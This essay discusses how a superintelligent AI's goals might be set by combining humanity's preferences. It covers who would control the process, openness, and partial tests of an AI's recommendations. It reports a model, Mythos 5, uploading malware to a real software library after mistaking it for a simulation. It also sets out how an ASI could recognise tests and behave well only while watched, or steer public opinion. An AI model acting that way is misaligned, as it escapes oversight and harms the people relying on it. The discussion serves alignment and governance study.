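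This is right about an ASI with no instructions, but people could supply some. They could, for example, ask it to find the process that best meets the five conditions of faithfulness. The theorems from earlier would still apply. If no process can meet every condition in full, someone has to decide how much manipulation to accept in exchange for more equality, or how strongly to protect Steve from people who want to punish him. Whoever writes the request would have to settle these trade-offs or leave them to the ASI. Asking for a design therefore leaves people with a smaller, more abstract task, which may be easier to agree on.

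The ASI could also present several designs, explain what each would lead to, and let people choose. Cederborg worries that a definition of "explain" that works well for ordinary subjects might fail here, and that the AI could unintentionally convince someone to adopt a disastrous process. The persuasion experiments make this more plausible, since participants were very poor at noticing when an AI had told them something false.

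There may also be little time to ask. Cederborg and Chi, in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* (2024), argue that it might be hard or impossible to build sufficiently helpful AI assistants without accidentally settling part of the answer. They want people to study proposed goals now, before anyone can carry them out. In the 2025 discussion, another commenter replied that developers are much more likely to build AI that follows instructions, so researchers should study that first. Cederborg answered that an obedient AI is the first step in Arbital's own plan, and that people still need to decide what comes second.

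Cederborg's broadest claim, in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), is that the trouble is inherent in any AI that does what a group wants. Because a group and an individual are different kinds of thing, he sees no reason why serving one should be good for the other. He compares a group to a man called Gregg who wants to upload his mind to a computer and have his body destroyed. An AI that did what Gregg wanted would kill all his cells, and this would not be a malfunction.

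The comparison isn't quite fair, because a group's wishes come from its members, whereas Gregg's cells have no wishes that could count towards his. A process that gives each person strong protections could still take its goals from everybody. Cederborg would say that such an AI no longer does what the group wants, so the dispute is partly about what that phrase means. The rest of his argument holds up well, because one person in eight billion has almost no influence over what a group decides to do with her, and extrapolating everyone's wishes doesn't give her any more.

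## Who would start such a process, and how could its result be checked?

Even a perfect design for combining everyone's preferences would go unused unless someone with an ASI had a reason to use it. Ruthenis saw three possible outcomes. A small group could end up with all the power and, if its members were kind, might ask their ASI to develop a faithful process. Power could pass to some unstable process, perhaps one as broken as he thinks US presidential elections are. Or people could stop building ASI and look for slower ways to become more intelligent, such as brain-computer interfaces, mind uploading, or genetic technology for having more intelligent children.

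Michael Dickens, another commenter, added a fourth. Humanity could pause AI development indefinitely, find a robust way to combine preferences, write it into law, and resume after solving the other safety problems. He admitted that this was unlikely and that more than one of his steps skipped over most of the work. Ruthenis asked who would carry it out. He said a few researchers might find a good method, but governments already ignore many ideas that look good on paper. He thought smarter children or brain implants would spread more easily because, like AGI, they offer profit and geopolitical power.

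That comparison supports his argument less than it seems to. Profit might spread brain implants, but it wouldn't give the people who had them a reason to adopt a fair process, and smarter people can still want different futures. The advantage of the slower routes is that children take about twenty years to grow up, so no small group could use those routes to overtake everyone else within months.

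A pause would need the consent of the people who are racing. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for companies to slow down. According to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), he proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, shared safety standards among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with China where possible. But he also wrote that America's lead over China limits how far those companies could slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI backed the call but stressed that pacing doesn't mean stopping, and President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated. The public seems keener on something like Dickens's first step, but isn't in a position to take it. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards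 are in place.

*Aligned to whom?*, a page on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, advises world leaders to agree on a halt first and leave an ASI's goals for later. It argues that governments will race to build an ASI if they believe that whoever builds it gets to choose its goals. The page says this belief is false, because nobody can yet give an AI any particular goal. Dickens's plan mostly fits this advice, since it doesn't require agreement on a method before the pause begins.

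Vladimir Nesov, the commenter, had a milder doubt, that an ASI's goals might mostly form on their own. Present systems fall somewhere between having goals their developers chose and having goals that formed on their own. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that Neerav Kingsland, of Anthropic's internal think tank, wouldn't claim that Claude always follows its written constitution. In one case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model wrongly concluded that it was using a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real software library. Nesov's doubt weakens the claim that a small group would control the future, but it doesn't give anyone else more control. If an ASI's goals formed by accident from its training data, people who had written a lot online would probably influence those goals more than people who had written nothing, without anyone having agreed to it.

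### Can openness keep power from concentrating?

Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, used to think secrecy was safer. He feared that openness would start a race, and that someone who cut corners on safety or used AI aggressively would win it. He now thinks the race is happening anyway, and that secrecy mostly hides the work from people who should know about it. For example, the Manhattan Project kept its work on the first atomic bombs secret from Congress, but the Soviet Union still found out about it.

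He guessed that companies have a new capability for about three to nine months before they announce it, and he expected leaders to keep an AGI secret for longer. They would probably tell the president, even if they meant to seize power. A president who learned of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who was already part of it would see the whistleblower as a traitor.

Kokotajlo wants a compromise between this secrecy and giving the models away. The public would know what the newest systems can do, and at least ten thousand outside researchers could test them under heavy monitoring. The company would publish a safety case, a document explaining why its systems aren't a danger, and its employees could criticise it publicly without permission. The company would keep the weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model, away from terrorists. He also wants chief executives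 to promise publicly not to train AGI in secret.

He concedes that the same tiny group would still make the decisions, so openness would let other people give their views but not decide. Ruthenis could reply that whoever picks the goals still holds the power. But a group that wants an ASI to obey it alone needs time to work without the knowledge of anyone who could stop it, and openness would take away much of that time. Openness doesn't settle who should have power, but it makes power harder to seize. It is also practical, because companies could start next month, long before anyone agrees on how to combine preferences.

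### What would the people in charge want?

Suppose a company director mainly wants comfort, safety and a long life. She values total control of the future at 100 and losing a struggle for control at 0. She values an equal share in a process for all of humanity at 90, because an ASI could make everyone rich. Fighting for control makes sense for her only if she has more than a 90% chance of winning, so she has good reason to hand over power. But a director with a grand vision for the species might value an equal share at only 5, and would then fight even with a 6% chance of winning. Idealists may therefore have more reason to keep control than selfish people do.

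According to *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, people in charge of AGI projects like power and, by definition, like their own values somewhat better than humanity's combined values. The post also argues that an AI that follows instructions is probably easier to build than one that serves everyone's values, which would give these people an excuse to do what they wanted anyway. Fear could also keep leaders from giving up power. Kokotajlo imagines them worrying that they would then end up on trial for reckless decisions they made along the way. They might ask their AIs how to avoid that.

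The group could also include everyone but give itself extra weight. If twelve directors wanted a third of all votes and there were eight billion other voters, each director would need about 333 million votes, which would be hard to defend in public. The directors would do better with less noticeable methods, such as setting the fallback in their own favour, reserving a veto, or leaving certain questions out of the process.

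Yudkowsky argues against all this by having designers ask what advice they would give to builders whom they consider evil, but who sincerely fear making a mistake. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers advising an atheist American in their position. He wouldn't listen if they told him to follow the Qur'an, but they could ask him to include the whole world and to look for what people would want if they knew more, and he would ask the same of them. Similarly, if Dennis thinks he should own the world, Yudkowsky would delete Dennis's name from the advice before reading it.

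This is a good test of whether a rule is fair, but it will only influence people who already want to be fair. A group that holds the only ASI doesn't need a rule that its enemies could accept. It is better to get promises to share control earlier, when nobody knows who will build the first ASI. If five companies each have a one in five chance of building it, each has an 80% chance of being an outsider whom such a promise would protect. Once one of them has built it, that company loses this reason to keep its promise, and there may be no court strong enough to force it to.

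So outsiders would need some physical or technical control before the ASI existed. For example, the company might be unable to change the system's goals unless people from several other institutions also entered their keys. The independent evaluators in Amodei's proposal would have access like an employee's, and Anthropic committed to that step at once. They might notice that someone was giving the directors extra weight, but access alone wouldn't let them stop it. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, suggests an international project that brings the relevant parties together to build the most influential AIs. That would make a secret power grab harder, but the parties would then be the controlling group, and someone would have to choose them.

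### Does the public have a say now?

In January 2026 Anthropic published an 84-page constitution for Claude. More than a dozen outsiders reviewed it, including law lecturers, a California judge and a Vatican official. One reviewer, Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard, noted that Anthropic openly says the document isn't a constitution in the legal sense, one that flows "from the governed". Microsoft published its own code of conduct for AI in September.

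Obsolete's critical article *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* collects Amodei's statements about giving governments a role. In February 2026 he suggested that representative governments could have input into Claude's constitution, but said he wouldn't do this yet because legislatures are so slow. In September he told CBS that he could imagine some kind of joint governance by democratically elected governments, which would take years to set up. The article points out that he also thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. If he is right about both timelines, it could arrive before governments have a role in steering it.

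OpenAI similarly opposes AI controlled by a few people in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), and says it is investing in public feedback to help keep humanity in control. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, notes that the company has also called for key decisions about AI to be made through democratic processes. When OpenAI introduced its 2025 survey, it said that "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, though its own reviewers made the final decisions.

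None of these commitments lets voters, an assembly or a legislature change a model's goals against the company's wishes. Amodei's September proposals wouldn't either, because they deal with the speed and safety of development. A law could force a company to accept such a change. Austin reports that 57% of Americans want immediate federal regulation, but adds that few people have described what a more democratic system would look like.

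*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents the whole of humanity and is independent of companies and governments. The assembly is meant to slow AI down, but it could also review an ASI's goals. The directors would still have to obey its decisions, and an assembly without ties to any government would have no police or courts to enforce them.

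### Why nobody can redo the sum

Suppose that, despite all this, a group asks its ASI what humanity wants, and the ASI recommends future B. Officials can recount the ballots when people doubt an election, but nobody could check the ASI's recommendation this way. It would rest on predictions of what eight billion people would want if they reflected for years, and only the ASI could make those predictions.

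Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. It takes a while to find the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 89 × 97 is right. There is no similarly quick way to check the claim that humanity would choose B after years of reflection. To confirm it fully, people would have to do that reflection themselves. Common sense won't settle it either, because good and broken extrapolations may both reach conclusions that surprise us.

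The ASI could explain its answer, but it might be wrong or persuade people of something false. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, argue that to confirm that an AI is accurate in new areas, or that it pursues our goals, we need a check that doesn't depend entirely on the systems we are checking. They write about scientific research, but an ASI's account of what humanity wants needs such a check even more. People would have to rely on partial tests, each of which could expose some errors.

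### What partial tests could show

The most direct test is to compare predictions with real verdicts. Before 1,000 people spend a month discussing a question, the ASI could write down what each of them will decide and seal the list. If it gets 950 right, it understands how people change their minds over a month. Yudkowsky expected the attempt to fail early, visibly and harmlessly if an AI couldn't predict human moral judgments. This test would show such a failure.

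The organisers would have to keep the predictions secret, because a prediction can change what it predicts. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an election forecast that brings out more supporters of the underdog. The ASI would also have to stay out of the discussions, or it could pass by steering people towards its predictions.

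A month is also much shorter than the years of reflection that matter. Suppose the ASI predicts each month of a person's thinking correctly 99% of the time, and an error never corrects itself. After ten years it would still be right about only 30% of people ($0.99^{120} \approx 0.30$). The real figure could be much higher, if people who depart from the predicted path tend to return to it, or much lower, and nobody could find out which without waiting ten years.

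The organisers could also rerun the whole extrapolation with the arguments in a different order or the instructions worded differently. If the answer changed from B to C, they would know that it depended on something that shouldn't matter. But problems could remain even if every rerun agreed. If one possible ordering in seven led to a different answer, 20 random reruns would still all agree about 5% of the time. And if every version of the instructions contained the same mistake, such as leaving out children, the ASI would repeat it in every rerun.

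The organisers could test for favouritism by swapping people's identities, for example by giving the ASI a director's wishes under a farmer's name and the farmer's wishes under the director's. If the result shifted toward whichever wishes carried the director's name, someone would have designed the process to favour her. This test applies Yudkowsky's rule about Dennis. But a dishonest designer could favour the director without using her name, by giving more weight to people who understand machine learning or own shares in AI companies. The test would miss this unless the organisers swapped those facts too. It also checks only how the process treats the people it counts, so it couldn't help anyone the designers had left out.

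A second ASI could check the first. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments hand over power only if separate AIs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all agree on the plan, with human and AI investigators watching for collusion. If each AI had an independent 10% chance of making a certain mistake, all three would make it in one case in a thousand. But the companies train on much of the same text with similar methods. If that made the three AIs always err together, all three would make the mistake in one case in ten. Requiring agreement therefore protects better against one company's ambition than against a shared error. The check also requires three ASIs, and the first company to build one may not wait for the others.

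Another weakness of all these tests is that an ASI might recognise them. Mythos 5 did harm because it mistook the real world for a simulation. A more capable system with bad intentions could tell the two apart, behave well during tests, and give its true answer only when that answer would be acted on.

Delay would help people catch some of what the tests miss. If the ASI waited ten years before acting on its answer, people could study the plan, argue about it, and notice if their enthusiasm wore off, as it mostly did in the AI persuasion experiments. But about 60 million people die every year, and an ASI might have saved many of them.

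The ASI could also act in ways that people can undo. A commenter under *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that any plan should at least be reversible by humans, because even well-meant actions have effects that nobody foresees. The people who started the Industrial Revolution didn't know they were changing the climate. Bentham's Bulldog wants a legal way for humans to take power back after an early handover, something like a constitutional convention. But some results can't be undone, such as the death of a language or the creation of a trillion new minds. People would also have to still want power back, and an ASI that shaped what everyone read and heard could stop them from wanting it.

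### The last judge

In 2004 Yudkowsky considered having one person make a final check. Before the ASI acted, a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, would look at the predicted outcome and could only tell the ASI to go ahead or stop.

He wasn't sure it was a good idea, because it lets people of the past veto the future. Someone from the America of 1800 who saw the year 2000 would be glad or angry about the end of slavery, depending on his views, but even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Any good future will probably contain something that horrifies us, and the judge would have to tell this kind of horror from the kind that signals a real disaster. If Yudkowsky's worry about infants who never grow up came true, for example, the judge would see the weeping parents, read the wise philosophical defence of what had happened to their children,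 and have to decide whether to shut the ASI down.

Even a nervous judge could be useful, however. Suppose 80% of the outcomes that reach her are good, and she rejects 90% of the bad ones but also half of the good ones, because they shock her. Out of 100 outcomes, she would accept 40 good ones and 2 bad ones, so about 95% of those she accepted would be good. She would also stop the other 58. Using such a judge makes sense if stopping means that humanity carries on much as before, but much less sense if a more reckless company is a month behind. And if the ASI could present outcomes so skilfully that she accepted bad ones as often as good ones, only 80% of those she accepted would be good, the same as without her.

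Limiting her to a single yes or no also limits her power, but only if a refusal ends the process. Otherwise each new attempt would give her more choice, just as extra definitions of "want" would give Yudkowsky's programmers more choice. Yudkowsky feared that a judge would meddle, and said he would want the al-Qaeda programmers to surround their judge with safeguards in case they found out that everyone ends up an atheist. The directors of an AI company might also be tempted to appoint a friend. A randomly selected jury would be harder to corrupt and easier for others to accept, though all its members would see the same presentation from the same ASI.

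### Would a correct prediction be enough?

Suppose the ASI passed every test and was right that, after ten years of discussion, 70% of humanity would choose B. It could then bring about B today, without the discussion. Heidari and Mohseni think this would leave out something essential. They wouldn't let even an AI that knew people's values perfectly choose which questions scientists should study. They also argue that if an AI could predict an election with certainty, announcing the winner wouldn't replace the election, because the result gets its authority from citizens who deliberate and vote. They accept that people can delegate routine choices and should save full deliberation for the most important ones. The choice of an ASI's goals would surely be one of the most important.

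Trivedi and colleagues give a more practical reason, which is that an arrangement works only while people keep accepting it. When leaders bypass public participation, people resist, find ways round the rules or withdraw. This is a good argument about governments and companies, which need cooperation, but a weaker one about an ASI that could carry out B without it. The moral argument doesn't depend on whether resistance would succeed.

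Bentham's Bulldog disagrees, arguing that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions because they could be wiser, kinder and faster than people. They should first have done well at smaller tasks, such as running a company, and there should be strong evidence that they have no hidden aims, are excellent at philosophy, and will keep revising their values. We already hand decisions to elected representatives, and we don't let children vote or let people who know nothing about cancer choose its treatments. On this view, giving humans a veto over a much wiser AI would be like giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

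But the examples of chess, elected representatives and doctors support delegating the means much more than delegating the goals. Carlsen and the beginner both want to win, and chess has rules about who has won, but no such rules exist for the future of the world. Voters can remove their representatives, and a patient who lets her doctor choose a drug still decides whether a longer life is worth the side effects.

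Bentham's Bulldog wants the AIs to follow moral truths, if there are any, which is also a different goal from faithfulness. Most people would then reject some of the AIs' most important advice, perhaps about the suffering of wild animals. As a compromise, humans could keep the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe. If there are no moral truths, the AIs should act like a parliament that gives each moral theory seats in proportion to the support it would have after ideal reflection. That would be preference agglomeration, and it would need protection against the kind of threats that Cederborg found in a parliament of delegates.

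Much of this disagreement depends on whether there is a fact for the ASI to predict. If nearly every honest discussion would end with people choosing B, they lose less when the ASI skips the discussion. But if some discussions would end in B and others in C, depending on who spoke first, there is no settled choice to predict. People would make that choice by talking and voting, and an ASI that announced B would be making it for them. So the case for actual deliberation is strongest on questions where extrapolation is least stable.

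Yudkowsky's own proposal leaves room for real voting. He expected that as people learned more and grew wiser, their decisions would come to match their volitions, and direct votes could then replace CEV. The problem is that the ASI, which would rely on prediction until people were ready to vote, would also decide when they were ready.

The ASI could also make a proposal and leave the decision to people now. Heidari and Mohseni welcome AI that combines people's preferences and suggests a plan, as long as people set the standards for judging it, can state their reasons for adopting it, and keep real authority to reject it. A worldwide yes-or-no vote would meet some of these conditions, but the ASI would still have the power to write the question. Voters might also reject a plan that they would have supported after more study, as may have happened in British Columbia, and some people would die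 waiting for a second vote. I still think a vote is the better choice when a plan can't be undone, because people could later approve a plan they had wrongly rejected.
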